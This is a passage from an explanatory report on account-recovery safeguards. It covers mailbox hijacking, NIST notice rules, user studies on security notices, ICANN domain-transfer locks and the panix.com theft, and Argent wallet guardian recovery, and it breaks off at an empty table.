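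Other hijackers left the owner in control and hid their activity with filters that moved their correspondence with the victim's friends to the trash or spam folder. In the November 2012 sample, hijackers had created forwarding rules in 15 per cent of accounts and set a reply address in 26 per cent. The study doesn't report that the filters targeted security notices, but a filter could hide those just as easily. A thief who controlled Maria's mailbox could help Tom get into her Bitwarden vault by deleting the warning. Microsoft tells owners who have recovered a hijacked account to check its forwarding, connected accounts and automatic replies.

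Some notices fail to reach the owner even when no one interferes with them. Some email providers close unused addresses and let other people register them, and Benko and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this had happened to 7 per cent of the recovery addresses Google's users had given. A warning sent to one of these would reach a stranger, or a hijacker who had registered the address on purpose. About 5 per cent of Google's recovery emails bounced, often because the owner had mistyped the address. In claims from February 2013, recovery succeeded 81 per cent of the time by text message and 75 per cent by email, but only 14 per cent when the claimant had neither and relied on security questions or a manual review. These rates measure recovery rather than the delivery of warnings, but both depend on contact details that still belong to the owner.

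### What NIST requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical requirements for logging in to government systems. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) require notice after every account recovery. A service must support at least two notification addresses for each account and send the notice to all of them except postal addresses, which have their own rules. The notice must include clear instructions and contact information in case the recipient did not request the recovery.

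The rules for postal addresses deal with a thief who controls the owner's email. Suppose Maria's only electronic address on file is an email account that Tom has broken into. He requests a recovery code, receives it there and uses it, and the warning goes to the same account. In this case, NIST requires the service to send a letter as well, if it has a postal address for her. It also requires a letter when the account has the highest of NIST's three levels of login security, or when the service has no other kind of address.

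NIST does not require a waiting period or a chance to veto. It says only that recovery "may involve extended waiting times", depending on the situation and the methods a service offers. A service could therefore follow the rule by handing over the account immediately and telling the owner afterwards. The letter might reach Maria several days after Tom got in, so she could report the fraud but not prevent it.

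NIST also calls for faster action against compromised credentials than Microsoft takes against a hijacker's email address. It tells services to suspend or invalidate a compromised authenticator (a credential used to log in, such as a password or a security key) promptly after detecting the compromise, and it considers failing to do so usually more serious than cancelling a valid one by mistake. An email address that receives recovery codes is not quite an authenticator, and the guideline does not cover personal Microsoft accounts. But NIST permits temporary suspension, which the owner can reverse by logging in with another valid credential. In a dispute like Lo's, suspending the newer address for the 30 days would have kept the hijacker out without deleting anything, if the owner's old address was still on record to show which one was newer.

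NIST also allows the notice to go to someone the owner has designated, so Maria could name Daniel to receive warnings without giving him access to the account. If Tom made a false claim while she was unconscious, Daniel would be notified, though under NIST's minimum rule he might not be notified until Tom already had access to the account.

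## Experiments on how people respond to security notices

An owner can veto a false claim only if she sees the notice, understands it and acts on it. Studies have tested these steps with notices about logins and passwords, but none tested whether owners veto a pending handover, so the results apply only roughly to vetoes. Cancelling a claim takes less effort than inventing and remembering a new password, and a notice with a deadline may seem more urgent than one about a login that has already happened. But Maria may be less wary of a request from Daniel than of a login from an unknown computer.

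### A login that never happened

In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024) recruited American adults who didn't know the study was about security. It looked like a psychology experiment on mental rotation (picturing a shape from another angle). Each participant created an account with a personal email address. A week later, 110 of them logged in for a second round and received an email about that login. The other 119 expected to hear nothing for another week, but received a notice of a login they had not made, supposedly from Chrome on a Windows computer in California. The researchers modelled the email on 72 real login notices and included instructions for people who didn't recognise the login. Two days after the notice, they invited everyone to complete a final questionnaire.

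None of the 110 people who had logged in changed their password, so the notice caused no false alarms. Among the 119 who had not logged in, 26 (22 per cent) changed theirs.

| Response to a notice of a login the participant had not made | People out of 119 |
|---|---|
| **Remembered the notice** | 94 |
| **Understood that it reported a new login** | 94 |
| **Thought the account was or might be compromised** | 46 |
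| **Changed the password** | 26 |

Each row counts answers to a separate question, so the 94 people in the first row are not necessarily the 94 in the second. The largest drop is between the number who understood that somebody had logged in and the number who saw this as a threat. Another 22 people took the email as information that needed no response.

About two-thirds of the participants who were asked said they read the email immediately, and most of the others said they read it within a few hours. The 26 who changed their passwords did so before the final stage, but the study doesn't report how long they took.

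The account was worth very little to its owners, and seven people gave this as their reason for doing nothing. The researchers expect more people would protect an account they cared about. But other features of the study probably made participants look more attentive than ordinary owners. Participants knew that invitations to later rounds would come by email, and the results include only people who responded to those invitations. Of the 613 people who passed the first attention check, 252 finished, and almost all the others dropped out after the first stage. Some of them may not read their email, which would make them especially likely to miss a notice about a claim. Participants also answered the questions about understanding after the researchers had explained the study, and with the notice on the screen.

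Maximilian Golla, the study's co-author, defends the result in Koltermann (2024), *Login Notifications*, an article from the research centre CISPA. He says that notices add to a strong password instead of replacing it, so they can help in about 20 per cent of the cases in which the password fails. That is a fair defence of login notices, but a recovery claim bypasses the password, and the notice may then be the owner's only remaining protection. If owners vetoed false claims as rarely as these participants changed their passwords, nearly four in five of those claims would succeed.

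### Notices that owners do not see

Of the 93 people who kept their password after the false login notice, 25 could not remember receiving it. Across both groups, 48 people had no memory of the email, but a hidden tracking image showed that 26 of them had opened it. A service therefore can't treat an opened email as proof that the owner knows about a claim.

*Who is Trying to Access My Account?*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, compares what people say they would do about a security notice with what a small group did. In a survey of 258 Americans about notices caused by someone else's actions, 76 per cent said they would look at such a notice immediately and 7 per cent said they would never check it.

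The researchers also recruited 15 students on their campus in China, supposedly to evaluate web design, and sent each three fake Google security notices in the week before an interview. Nine students looked at the notices only after a long time. Six glanced at the subject line or skimmed the message and dismissed it as spam. Two said their email had filtered the notices out, and two others said they rarely checked their email.

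The gap between the two groups is large, but the groups are hard to compare. The students were a tiny sample from another country. The researchers had also sent the messages through a service that forges the sender's address, so the filters and the students who suspected spam were right. A genuine notice from Google might reach more inboxes, unless a hijacker had set up a filter to hide it.

### Notices that owners take for routine or for phishing

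Some people who see a notice decide that it doesn't matter. In Markert and colleagues' study, 15 of the people told about the false login said they had not acted because of a spontaneous reaction, such as not thinking much of the email. Another 11 said that they had logged in themselves, though they had not. The researchers suspect that some of these 11 gave the answer they thought looked best. But the researchers had chosen a common browser and location for the false login, as a sensible attacker would, and these matched the actual browser and location of 10 participants.

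An owner would be less likely to mistake a claim by a named contact for their own activity. But Maria might remember naming Daniel and assume the email is a routine confirmation of that choice.

Frequent notices make this mistake more likely. Markert and colleagues found that services including Etsy and GitLab sent an email after every login, but only 9 per cent of participants wanted that. In Wei and colleagues' survey, 44 per cent said frequent notices about other people's attempts would annoy them. A request for emergency access is rare, but the email about it arrives among many others that Maria has learned to ignore.

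Other owners mistake a genuine notice for a trick. In the same survey, 46 per cent thought that an attacker might have sent the notices as phishing. Wei and colleagues contrast this with the 1 per cent who mentioned phishing in Markert and colleagues' study. However, the survey offered a list of possible senders, while Markert and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words why they had received the email. When Markert and colleagues asked people why they had not changed their password, 14 of the 119 who received the false login notice said that the email looked suspicious.

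Suspicion does little harm if the owner then checks the account by a safe route. Sahin, Sahin and Li, in *Was This You?*, interviewed 20 Americans, of whom 12 recalled notices about malicious login attempts. All 12 said they changed their passwords, and 10 said they went to the website themselves instead of using the link in the email. The interviews relied on memory, and people may be more likely to remember the times they responded well.

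However, checking the account may not be enough for a veto. Wei and colleagues found that 65 per cent of respondents would log in to look for suspicious activity and do nothing more if they found none. One of the students who saw a fake notice tried to log in, found that everything seemed normal and concluded that the email was spam.

Maria could make the same check during a waiting period and be badly misled, because Tom has not entered her vault yet and her passwords and files would look just as she left them. A notice at login, like LastPass's, would reach an owner who distrusts the email but checks her account.

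### Owners who do not know what to do

Wei and colleagues' survey covered notices about a login with the correct password from an unfamiliar device, an account locked after too many wrong passwords, and a request to reset a forgotten password. Respondents felt much the same about all three, mostly suspicious, nervous and anxious. But 36 per cent said they didn't know how to respond, and another 19 per cent said they might not know. The general public would probably do worse, because the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with computer security.

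The password reset notice is the closest of the three to a notice of a recovery claim, because in both cases someone is trying to get into an account without the password. Respondents were also more likely to ignore it. One respondent attributed such messages to automated programs working through lists of email addresses.

Owners can often safely ignore a reset message they didn't request, because the link goes to their own mailbox and an attacker gains nothing unless he can read it. But in a delayed handover, ignoring the notice lets the claim succeed. Maria may have learned from years of harmless reset messages to ignore such notices, including the one she needs to answer.

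Services also give conflicting advice, and one of the students asked which she was supposed to trust. Wei and colleagues collected 161 notices from popular websites and found that some told recipients to ignore the message if they had not made the request, while others told them to contact the help centre at once.

People who know what to do may still respond in different ways. In the survey, 104 people had previously received a notice that someone else had triggered. Of these, 45 (43 per cent) said they had changed their password, 28 said they had checked the account and 9 said they had done nothing. The reported rate of password changes is about twice what Markert and colleagues observed. Some of the difference may be because people care more about their real accounts than about an account for a psychology test. But the survey also relied on people to remember what they had done and to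 admit it if they had done nothing.

### Owners who act too late

The best evidence on timing comes from an older case. In 2016, LinkedIn learned that email addresses and scrambled passwords from a 2012 theft, covering more than 100 million members, had been released. It locked the affected accounts and emailed their owners asking them to reset their passwords. *I'm too busy to reset my LinkedIn password* (Huh, Kim and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 249 people who had received the email. The researchers took the dates from screenshots of the original email and the later confirmation rather than relying on participants' memory.

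Only 46 per cent had reset their password. Half of these people took 11.5 days or more, and the average was 26.3 days. About 15 per cent of all participants reset it on the day the email arrived. Those who had not reset their password most often said they were busy, seldom used LinkedIn or did not want to change it.

Together, these figures imply that about 23 per cent of the participants had acted within 11.5 days. If owners vetoed claims at the same pace, more than three-quarters of them would not have responded by the end of a seven-day wait.

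That is probably too pessimistic, because LinkedIn had already locked the accounts. An owner who put off the reset couldn't use the site but still had some protection, whereas an owner who puts off a veto loses control of the account. But the sample also leaves out some inattentive people. Huh and colleagues excluded 685 of the 943 people they recruited for failing the screenshot checks, which anyone who had deleted the email unread would have struggled to pass. The researchers recommend a reminder after about 11 days, but many of the waiting periods that password managers offer would have ended by then.

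### Wording and channel

*What was that site doing with my Facebook password?* (Golla, Wei and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these tests of wording. The researchers studied notices that companies send when passwords stolen from one site may endanger accounts on another, because many people reuse passwords. In the first study, 180 people imagined receiving one of six real notices, rebranded as coming from an invented company. Although 95.6 per cent gave action at least medium priority, only 29.3 per cent listed changing their password among the things they would do. Only about a fifth mentioned data theft from another company as a possible cause.

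For the second study, the researchers wrote a model notice and 14 variations, and showed one version to each of 588 people. 90.3 per cent said they would change their password, a higher share than in the first study. Better wording may account for only a small part of the rise, because the first study asked people to list their own actions, while the second asked directly whether they would change the password.

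The comparisons within the second study are more reliable because each person saw a version chosen at random. Naming the cause had the clearest benefit. When the notice explained that another company had probably lost the data and that many people reuse passwords, 44.7 per cent identified password reuse as a cause, compared with 10.3 per cent when it mentioned only a "potential security incident". Practical advice may also have helped, since people were more likely to say they would keep their old password when the notice left out both the advice about other accounts and the suggestions for further protection.

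Participants saw the notice as an email, a message inside an app, or a phone alert followed by a message in the app. Overall, 84.5 per cent said they would act within 24 hours, with no significant difference between versions. But all of them were already looking at the notice, so the study couldn't show which channel is best at reaching an owner who is busy or asleep. Their answers also seem optimistic, given that 15 per cent of Huh and colleagues' participants acted on the first day.

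An interruption may work better than a message the owner can put aside. In the first study, everyone shown a Facebook notice that blocked them from logging in rated action as a high priority, compared with 71 per cent of those shown an Instagram notice. The researchers suggest that the block made the difference, though the notices also differed in other ways. A password manager could require Maria to accept or refuse a pending claim before it opened her vault. She would see this request only if she logged in during the waiting period.

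Sahin and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to build a notice from parts that real websites use. Seventeen wanted it to give the specific reason for the warning, such as a new device or location. Fifteen preferred an alarming subject line because they might overlook a neutral one, but many distrusted words such as "Urgent". Some took "you signed in" as confirmation that they had logged in, even when they didn't remember doing so.

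These preferences don't show that such a notice would make more people act, and Sahin and colleagues call for larger experiments to test this. They also warn that an alarming tone could distress some recipients. The layout also needs testing on phones, because 89 per cent of Wei and colleagues' respondents preferred to read notices there and Markert and colleagues excluded mobile devices from their study.

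For Maria, the findings suggest an email with a subject line such as "Tom has asked to open your vault". It would give the date when Tom will get in if she does nothing, and explain where in her settings she can refuse. The email could include a link for convenience, but she shouldn't need it. Criminals could copy the email word for word, but an owner who is used to opening the settings herself would be safe whether or not the email was genuine.

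## Domain transfers, from the panix.com theft to the 2025 rules

Computers use a domain name such as panix.com to find a website and deliver email, so whoever controls the name can redirect both. The registrant is the person or business that owns the name. The registrar is the company that sells and manages the registration. The registry keeps the master list of all names with a particular ending, as VeriSign does for .com. Some registrars also sell through resellers, which deal with customers but have no contract with the registry.

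The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, sets the rules for moving domain names between registrars for .com and many other endings. The rules allow five days for an objection, and if nobody objects, the transfer goes ahead. Unlike a Bitwarden owner, who sends her refusal straight to the server that holds her vault, a domain owner depends on her registrar to pass on the notice and act on her answer, and the registrar may fail to do either.

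### How a transfer works

Suppose Maria wants to move her bakery's domain name to a cheaper registrar. The company she is leaving is called the losing registrar, and the company she is joining is called the gaining registrar. ICANN's *Transfer Policy Review Final Report* (2025) proposes 47 changes to the rules but keeps the basic order of events in a transfer.

1. Maria asks the losing registrar for an authorisation code, which is a password for that one domain name. The registrar has five days to supply it.
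2. She gives the code to the gaining registrar, which sends a transfer request to the registry.
3. The registry checks the code and tells the losing registrar that a transfer is pending.
4. The losing registrar writes to Maria about the request.
5. For five days, the losing registrar can cancel the transfer for a good reason, such as a reply from Maria that she never asked for it.
6. If the losing registrar doesn't cancel, the name moves to the gaining registrar.

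The losing registrar must not cancel a transfer merely because Maria hasn't answered. Her silence therefore counts as consent, as it does when Daniel asks for her vault, but here the rule isn't based on the possibility that she is incapacitated. One of the policy's aims is to let owners change registrar freely so that registrars have to compete. If the losing registrar could treat silence as a refusal, it could keep a customer by sending a message that few people noticed.

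Many registrars also offer a lock that blocks any transfer until the registrar removes it. With the lock on, an owner's silence stops a transfer instead of allowing it, so she doesn't have to read any warnings. But she must get the lock removed before she can move the name herself.

### The theft of panix.com

Public Access Networks Corporation, known as Panix, was an internet service provider in New York. Thousands of customers relied on panix.com for email and other services. *Guarding Against Domain Name Hijacking* (Koonce, 2005) dates the theft of the domain to Friday 14 January 2005. The fullest account is *Domain Name Hijacking* (2005), a report by ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, a group of volunteer experts who cannot enforce their advice.

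Panix's registrar was Dotster. The thief asked Fibranet, a British reseller for the Australian registrar Melbourne IT, to take over the name. As the gaining registrar, Melbourne IT had to get approval from Panix and check the approver's identity against the contact details in Whois, the public directory of domain owners. It had delegated this job to Fibranet, which never sent the required message to Panix's contact address.

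Dotster had five days to cancel the mistaken transfer after the registry told it that the transfer was pending. The rules at the time let a losing registrar choose whether to ask the owner, and Dotster didn't ask. The name moved to Melbourne IT, which changed the name servers, the computers that direct traffic for the domain, on Fibranet's instructions.

Panix discovered the change at about 1 a.m. on Saturday. Neither registrar had office staff on duty. Melbourne IT had people on call around the clock, but only for its own customers, and had not anticipated that anyone else might need them. Panix's engineers posted appeals on public mailing lists. They eventually found a senior employee's mobile number on Melbourne IT's website and reached that person at about 5 p.m., which was already Sunday morning in Melbourne.

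Melbourne IT could not confirm what had happened until its office opened on Monday morning, Melbourne time. It restored the old settings at about 5:30 p.m. on Sunday, New York time. Panix had spent 16 hours trying to reach somebody, then waited another 24 and a half hours for the repair. The domain name returned to Dotster through an ordinary transfer, which Dotster began at about 2 a.m. on Monday and Melbourne IT approved manually.

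In the meantime, customers' mail went to a default server that Fibranet ran, and some of it later bounced. Fibranet had suspected credit card fraud and locked the name, so the thief could make no further changes. Panix found no evidence that anyone had misused the mail, but it told customers to treat any sensitive information sent that weekend as compromised. Panix also gave them access to their mailboxes through panix.net, a second domain that the thief had not touched.

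### Why the five days did not help

An effective veto requires that the owner receive a notice, and Panix did not receive one because neither registrar sent it. The other three conditions would probably have been met. Panix's staff recognised the problem in the middle of the night and acted at once, and an explicit refusal from them would have entitled Dotster to cancel the transfer.

A longer wait wouldn't have helped either, because Panix didn't know about the transfer. If the transfer took its full five days, most of them fell in the working week, when both Dotster and Panix had staff at work. It then took effect just as the offices closed, and ICANN's committee thought the thief might have planned this.

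A registrar lock would have stopped the theft without anyone having to read an email, but panix.com was not locked. An authorisation code might also have stopped it. Registries for endings such as .org and .info already used these codes in 2005, but VeriSign was still preparing to introduce them for .com. A code only works as a password if each domain has its own, and the committee had to remind registrars not to use the same code for every domain they managed.

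Some observers blamed the policy rather than the companies. Seltzer (2005), in *ICANN Digs into Panix.com Domain Theft*, argued that rules ICANN had introduced the year before made it easier to fraudulently transfer names between registrars. The committee found no evidence that the new rules had caused any known attack, and it saw no case for returning to the old ones. The theft would have failed if Fibranet had followed the rules. But the rules made the second check optional, so once Fibranet skipped its own check, nobody else had to ask Panix about the transfer.

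The committee suggested that registrars look into making the losing registrar's message compulsory. It also wanted the losing registrar to send it to a different address from the one the gaining registrar used. Otherwise, a thief who had broken into one mailbox could approve the transfer and intercept the warning.

In another theft, in April 2005, the thief first took control of the domain's contact email address. Someone persuaded a fairly new support agent at the registrar Network Solutions to change the address for hushmail.com, which belonged to the secure email company Hush Communications. The caller then requested a password reset, received it at the new address and redirected the company's website to a defaced page. Nobody at Network Solutions had tried to contact Hush by telephone or any other means.

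Hush's customers tried to warn the company by email, but their messages did not arrive because its support address depended on the domain the attacker had redirected. The company learned of the attack from a website that listed defaced pages. Its chief technology officer regained the account through the billing contact, which the attacker had left unchanged. Most customers could reach the site again within 16 hours. The committee recommended notifying several or all of the contacts on record whenever a registration changes, and keeping an emergency address on a different domain.

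### The 60-day locks

ICANN's current transfer policy, which dates from 2016, includes a second kind of delay that begins after a change has taken effect. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) explains that a 60-day restriction on transfers follows the creation of a name, a transfer between registrars, or a change of registrant. A change of registrant includes a material change to the owner's name or organisation and any change to their email address. Registrars inconsistently apply the restrictions that follow creation and transfer.

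These locks stop a stolen name from moving to another registrar while the owner tries to get it back. If the 60-day lock had applied to panix.com, the thief could not have transferred the name again from Melbourne IT. Even with a single move, Melbourne IT had to confer with Dotster, Panix, the registry and Fibranet, and search two sets of records. Each further transfer would have added another company to convince, perhaps in another time zone.

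A lock on transfers matters most when the thief wants the name itself. In June 2005, sellers were asking $300,000 for PokerMachine.com and only $50 for PokerMachine.tv, which helps explain why thieves preferred .com. A lock does not stop a thief who wants to read mail or embarrass a company, and who gets what he wants in the first few hours. The Hushmail attacker, for example, never moved the name to another registrar.

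The 60-day lock after a change of registrant guards against a thief who gets into the owner's account and replaces her details with his own. He could otherwise approve a transfer immediately as the apparent owner. The lock keeps the domain name with a registrar that has dealt with the real owner and may still have her old details. Microsoft's 30-day hold instead delays the change of details itself.

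### What the locks cost honest owners

The same lock affects people who are only correcting their records. Suppose Maria wants to change registrar and notices her account still lists an email address she no longer uses. She updates it to receive messages about the transfer, and the update blocks the transfer for 60 days. If she had sold the bakery to Daniel, he would have to stay with her registrar for 60 days after the registration passed into his name. Registrars can let owners opt out of this lock, but that mainly helps people who know about it in advance.

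Waiting can do more harm to an owner whose registrar is failing. If Maria registered her name three weeks ago and the registrar has stopped answering its customers, she may have to wait another 39 days before she can request a transfer. Even then, the registrar must supply the authorisation code, which it may not do if it has no staff left. If it goes offline, her website and email may stop working while the lock still keeps her from moving the name, even though nobody is trying to steal it.

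Resellers can face this problem with a whole portfolio of names at once. Matt Lundstrom of the hosting company GlowHost told ICANN that resellers need much better protection when a registrar is sold, goes bankrupt, falls under sanctions or closes. He was concerned about the expense and technical difficulty for resellers, and about service interruptions for the people who own the names.

ICANN can arrange for another registrar to take over all of a failed registrar's names, so owners need not move them one by one. But it has had trouble finding a willing registrar when registries charge a fee, which can reach $50,000 for a transfer of 50,000 names or more. The ICANN recommendations would require registries to waive the fee when the transfer is involuntary, such as when ICANN terminates a registrar for breaking its rules. After some other bulk transfers, they would also bar the gaining registrar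 from imposing a new lock on owners who wanted to leave. These rules would help once someone had arranged a bulk transfer, but they would do less for Maria in the weeks when her registrar was failing and ICANN had not yet acted.

### Shorter locks and more notices

The working group that wrote the 2025 recommendations started in 2021. It proposed compulsory locks of 720 hours, or 30 days, after a new registration and after each transfer. The group argued that the lock after registration would leave time to discover payment problems and let trademark holders file complaints under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). The lock after a transfer would prevent a name from moving several times in quick succession. The group also thought that owners would find one rule easier to deal with than a 60-day restriction that varied between registrars.

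A registrar could lift the post-transfer lock early under certain conditions. The group had in mind cases such as agreement between the parties, sales through an escrow service (which holds the money until the buyer has the name), and evidence that a customer had broken the registrar's terms of use. The registrar would have to keep records of what it did.

Removing the lock early would spare some honest owners a pointless wait, but the recommendation allows registrars to do this without requiring it. A registrar that has stopped responding will not process Maria's request. After a theft, the customer asking the gaining registrar to lift the lock may be the thief, since he holds the account there, so the safety of the exception depends on how well the registrar checks whoever asks for it.

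The shorter lock probably gives up little protection against theft during ordinary absences. Suppose Tom breaks into Maria's registrar account and starts a transfer on the day she leaves for her ten-day trek. The transfer goes through on day 5. The present 60-day lock would hold the name at the new registrar until day 65, and the proposed one would hold it until day 35. Maria returns on day 10, so even the shorter lock would leave her 25 days to find the theft and complain. But if she were in hospital for six weeks, the name could have moved to another registrar before she came home.

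In both versions, the five-day window would have closed before she could object. The working group kept the losing registrar's message, which it renamed the Transfer Confirmation and called a critical feature of the overall security model, and left the window at five days. The short window favours owners who want to move quickly over owners who are away, who have to rely partly on the lock after the transfer.

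The group also recommended removing the 60-day lock after a change of registrant and no longer requiring both the old and the new registrant to confirm the change. It thought the lock frustrated owners and had not demonstrably prevented hijacking. It expected better authorisation codes, the 30-day lock after a transfer and a new notice to provide more security.

Thefts that a lock prevented are hard to count because nobody complains when a thief gives up. The lack of proof that the lock prevented thefts is therefore fairly weak evidence that it did nothing. But owners who could not leave their registrar did complain, and the Hushmail case shows how much damage an intruder can do without a transfer. The argument for ending the lock seems reasonable if the new notice reaches the right person.

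The recommended notices would tell an owner about each stage of a possible theft.

| Event | When the owner hears | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Her registrar issues an authorisation code** | Within 10 minutes | Ask the registrar to reset the code |
| **Another registrar requests the transfer** | During the five-day window | Refuse, so that her registrar can cancel |
| **The transfer is complete** | Within 24 hours | Ask for help to reverse it |
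| **Her name, organisation or email address on record changes** | Within 24 hours, unless she has opted out | Ask her registrar to correct the record |

The notice about the code is the most useful addition because it can reach Maria before anyone requests a transfer. The group also wanted registries to tell the losing registrar which company had requested the transfer, so that the Transfer Confirmation could name it. Panix's staff would almost certainly have recognized that something was wrong if a message had told them their domain name was moving to an Australian company they had never hired.

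Owners would be notified after a change to their details instead of being asked to confirm it beforehand. If a thief replaces an owner's email address, the owner will hear about it only if the registrar also writes to the old address. Registrars could let owners turn these notices off, after a warning, because the group was unsure that privacy rules justified sending them to people who didn't want them. Someone who had broken into an owner's account might turn them off too, unless the registrar asked for further proof of identity.

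Maria might also miss the notice of a completed transfer. If her contact address is on the stolen domain, as Panix's was, a thief who has redirected the domain's mail may receive the notice instead. The committee's old advice to keep a contact address on another domain would solve this and costs the owner almost nothing.

One recommendation removes the check that Fibranet skipped, so the gaining registrar would no longer have to get separate approval from the owner. Registrars had in practice stopped seeking that approval after GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect, and the working group observed that transfers had continued to function without it. Under the new rules, the registry would store the code and accept a transfer only if the code was valid, so a careless reseller could not skip this check.

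However, the change makes all of Maria's protection depend on one company, and perhaps on one mailbox, because the losing registrar issues the code, sends the warnings and cancels the transfer. If Tom can log in to her registrar account and read her email, he can obtain the code and delete every warning about it. The committee's 2005 suggestion to send the warning to a separate address would be more valuable now than it was when two companies were supposed to ask the owner.

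### Objections to the recommendations

ICANN received 11 public comments on the recommendations in 2025. Four generally supported them, five raised further points, one urged rejection and one was about something else. Two individuals wanted 60-day locks cut to 30 days, and a third thought a 30-day wait should be standard.

The Business Constituency, which represents commercial users within ICANN, backed the whole package, partly as a compromise. Its *BC Comment on Transfer Policy Review Working Group Final Report* (2025) acknowledged that the constituency might disagree with some aspects of the report, which had taken years to negotiate.

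The registrars' group supported the report but worried that removing some of the old wording might let an owner change her contact details during a dispute over the domain name. An owner accused of taking someone else's trademark could then try to confuse the case by appearing to be somebody else. ICANN staff replied that the UDRP already requires registrars to prevent such changes while a case is pending.

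The strongest opposition came from George Kirikos of Leap of Faith Financial Services. He wanted a push-based system, in which the owner's current registrar would send the name to the new registrar instead of the new registrar pulling it with a code. He also wanted the public registration data to show more information about pending transfers. The working group had discussed both ideas and preferred smaller changes. Kirikos attributed that preference to the number of registrars in the group and asked the ICANN Board to give the work to a more representative body.

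Under a push system, the owner would start a transfer by giving an instruction that named the destination. A thief who had stolen only a code could not use it. But a thief with full control of her account could give the instruction too, so the push system would not have removed the most serious remaining weakness. More public information might have helped more in that case, because a colleague or customer could have noticed a pending transfer while Maria was away. It would also have told strangers more about owners, when privacy law was pressing registrars to publish less.

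### Undoing a theft

The committee concluded in 2005 that the domain industry needed a quick way to restore a stolen name. ICANN already had a formal process for transfer disputes, but it was meant for cases where registrars disagreed and the matter could wait for days. In the Panix case, both registrars cooperated and everyone accepted that the name belonged to Panix, but restoring it still took more than 40 hours because nobody had planned how to do it.

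The committee outlined an alternative in which the registry and registrars would first confirm the owner's identity, then restore the old registration and lock the name while they investigated. Somebody would have to decide which cases were urgent and whether an allegation of fraud was believable. The committee admitted that this would often be difficult, because former and current holders can disagree in good faith about whether a transfer was authorised, and settling the question may require legal rather than technical expertise.

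Quick reversal would also make a new kind of false claim possible. Suppose Maria sells the bakery's name to Tom, receives his money, and then reports the name as stolen. If her registrar could get it back within hours on her word alone, she would have both the name and the money. Every buyer would face this risk until the reversal period ended. Quick reversal is much easier to justify in a case like Panix's, where no one disputed the owner's account of events, than whenever a former owner is unhappy.

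ICANN adopted part of what the committee wanted. Each registrar must now name a Transfer Emergency Action Contact, whom other registrars can reach about urgent transfer problems. The current policy requires a first response within four hours. The ICANN working group recommended extending this to 24 hours because it was concerned about the burden on registrars and the serious consequences for a company that missed the deadline.

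Panix had no emergency contact to call and took 16 hours to reach a person at Melbourne IT. Under the proposed rule, a registrar could take longer than that to send its first reply and still comply. The extra 20 hours the rule allows are understandable for a small registrar with no overnight staff, but they weaken the part of the system that matters most once the five-day window has closed. A 30-day lock keeps the name from moving again during those hours, but the owner's email may still be going to a stranger.

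Other changes to the emergency procedure would require the first message to go by email, so that both sides knew when the response period began, and would require the gaining registrar to report its progress at least every 72 hours. The losing registrar would normally have to make contact within 30 days of the loss or explain in writing why it had not. An owner who returned after six weeks would miss this deadline as well as the lock.

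None of these deadlines requires anyone to return the name by a certain time. The formal dispute process can order a remedy, but only a registrar can start it. Owners cannot file a case themselves, even if their registrar is unhelpful or has failed. The working group recognised this problem but recommended only a study of whether to open the process to owners and whether to create a separate one for people challenging improper transfers, including thefts. The registrar Tucows supported that study in its public comment.

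In 2005 the committee had also raised the possibility of making the registrar closest to the wrongdoer bear the financial and legal risk of a theft. In the Panix case that would have been Melbourne IT, which chose Fibranet as its reseller and could have checked its work. Liability would not have restored anyone's email that weekend, but it might have given Melbourne IT a reason to make sure somebody asked Panix before the transfer.

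### What is in force in 2026

The working group reached full consensus on all 47 recommendations at the end of January 2025. The council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for domain endings such as .com, approved them on 12 March, according to ICANN's *Notice of approved adoption* (2025). ICANN's bylaws required its Board to adopt the recommendations unless more than two-thirds of the directors decided the recommendations were against the interests of ICANN or its community.

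The Board took more than a year to decide. OpenSRS, the part of Tucows that serves resellers, reported that because of the delay, all the groups within the GNSO sent a letter asking for better communication about what the Board was reviewing. In June 2026, OpenSRS announced that the Board had adopted the recommendations.

Even after adoption, the rules stay the same until ICANN convenes a team to turn the recommendations into policy language and registrars and registries then change their systems. The registrars' group has asked for enough time to make these changes, and OpenSRS described updating its platform as a long-term task. The 2016 policy, with its 60-day locks and four-hour deadline for emergency replies, will therefore almost certainly still apply at the end of 2026.

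## Guardian recovery in the Argent wallet

Panix got its domain name back because two registrars agreed to undo a transfer. Nobody can undo a payment on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, so any protection has to come before the money moves.

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key (a long secret number), and whoever holds it can spend everything. A smart-contract wallet keeps the money in a program that runs on the network and allows only payments that meet its rules. These rules can limit what the owner's key can do alone, and can let other people replace the key if she loses it. Argent launched a wallet of this kind in 2018. Wright (2024), writing for the company in *Argent's 10 Security Secrets (& 2 bonus treats)*, explains that Argent can neither take its customers' assets nor stop customers from moving them. For the same reason, it can't take the money back from a thief.

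### How a recovery works

Suppose Maria keeps her savings in an Argent wallet. Her guardians can be friends, her own hardware wallet (a small device that stores a key) or Argent's automated guardian, which verifies her by phone and email. Argent includes this guardian in every wallet by default. If she loses her phone, she recovers the wallet as follows.

1. Maria installs the app on a new phone, which has a new key.
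2. She calls her guardians, and they check that they see the same row of emojis as she does. As with Bitwarden's fingerprint phrase, a match shows that nobody has substituted a different key.
3. At least half of the guardians, rounded up, sign the request. With N guardians this is ceil(N/2), where ceil means rounding up to a whole number.
4. The wallet locks, a 36-hour waiting period begins, and Argent notifies the owner by text message, email and phone alert.
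5. If nobody cancels the request in time, anyone can submit the transaction that completes it.

The last step is less dangerous than it sounds, because the request already names the new key and whoever completes it can't substitute another.

The wait is short compared with similar wallets. EthSystems' *Social Recovery*, a description of the general design, lists waits from 36 hours for Argent to 14 days for Candide, a competing product. Argent's own descriptions are inconsistent, and its security overview gives 48 hours. However, OpenZeppelin (2020), a security company, examined the wallet's code and reported a default of 36 hours.

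### Who can cancel

Suppose a burglar takes Maria's phone, gets past its security and can use her key. Her guardian, Daniel, starts a recovery to her new phone. The burglar receives the phone alert and wants to cancel the recovery. If the owner's key were always enough to cancel, he could block every recovery Maria attempted, much as Lo's hijacker could at Microsoft.

Argent therefore requires at least half of the group made up of the owner and her guardians to cancel a recovery. With N guardians, that means ceil((N + 1)/2) people, which is one person for one guardian and two people for two or three guardians. Argent's help pages give the same figures.

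| Guardians | Needed to start a recovery | Needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
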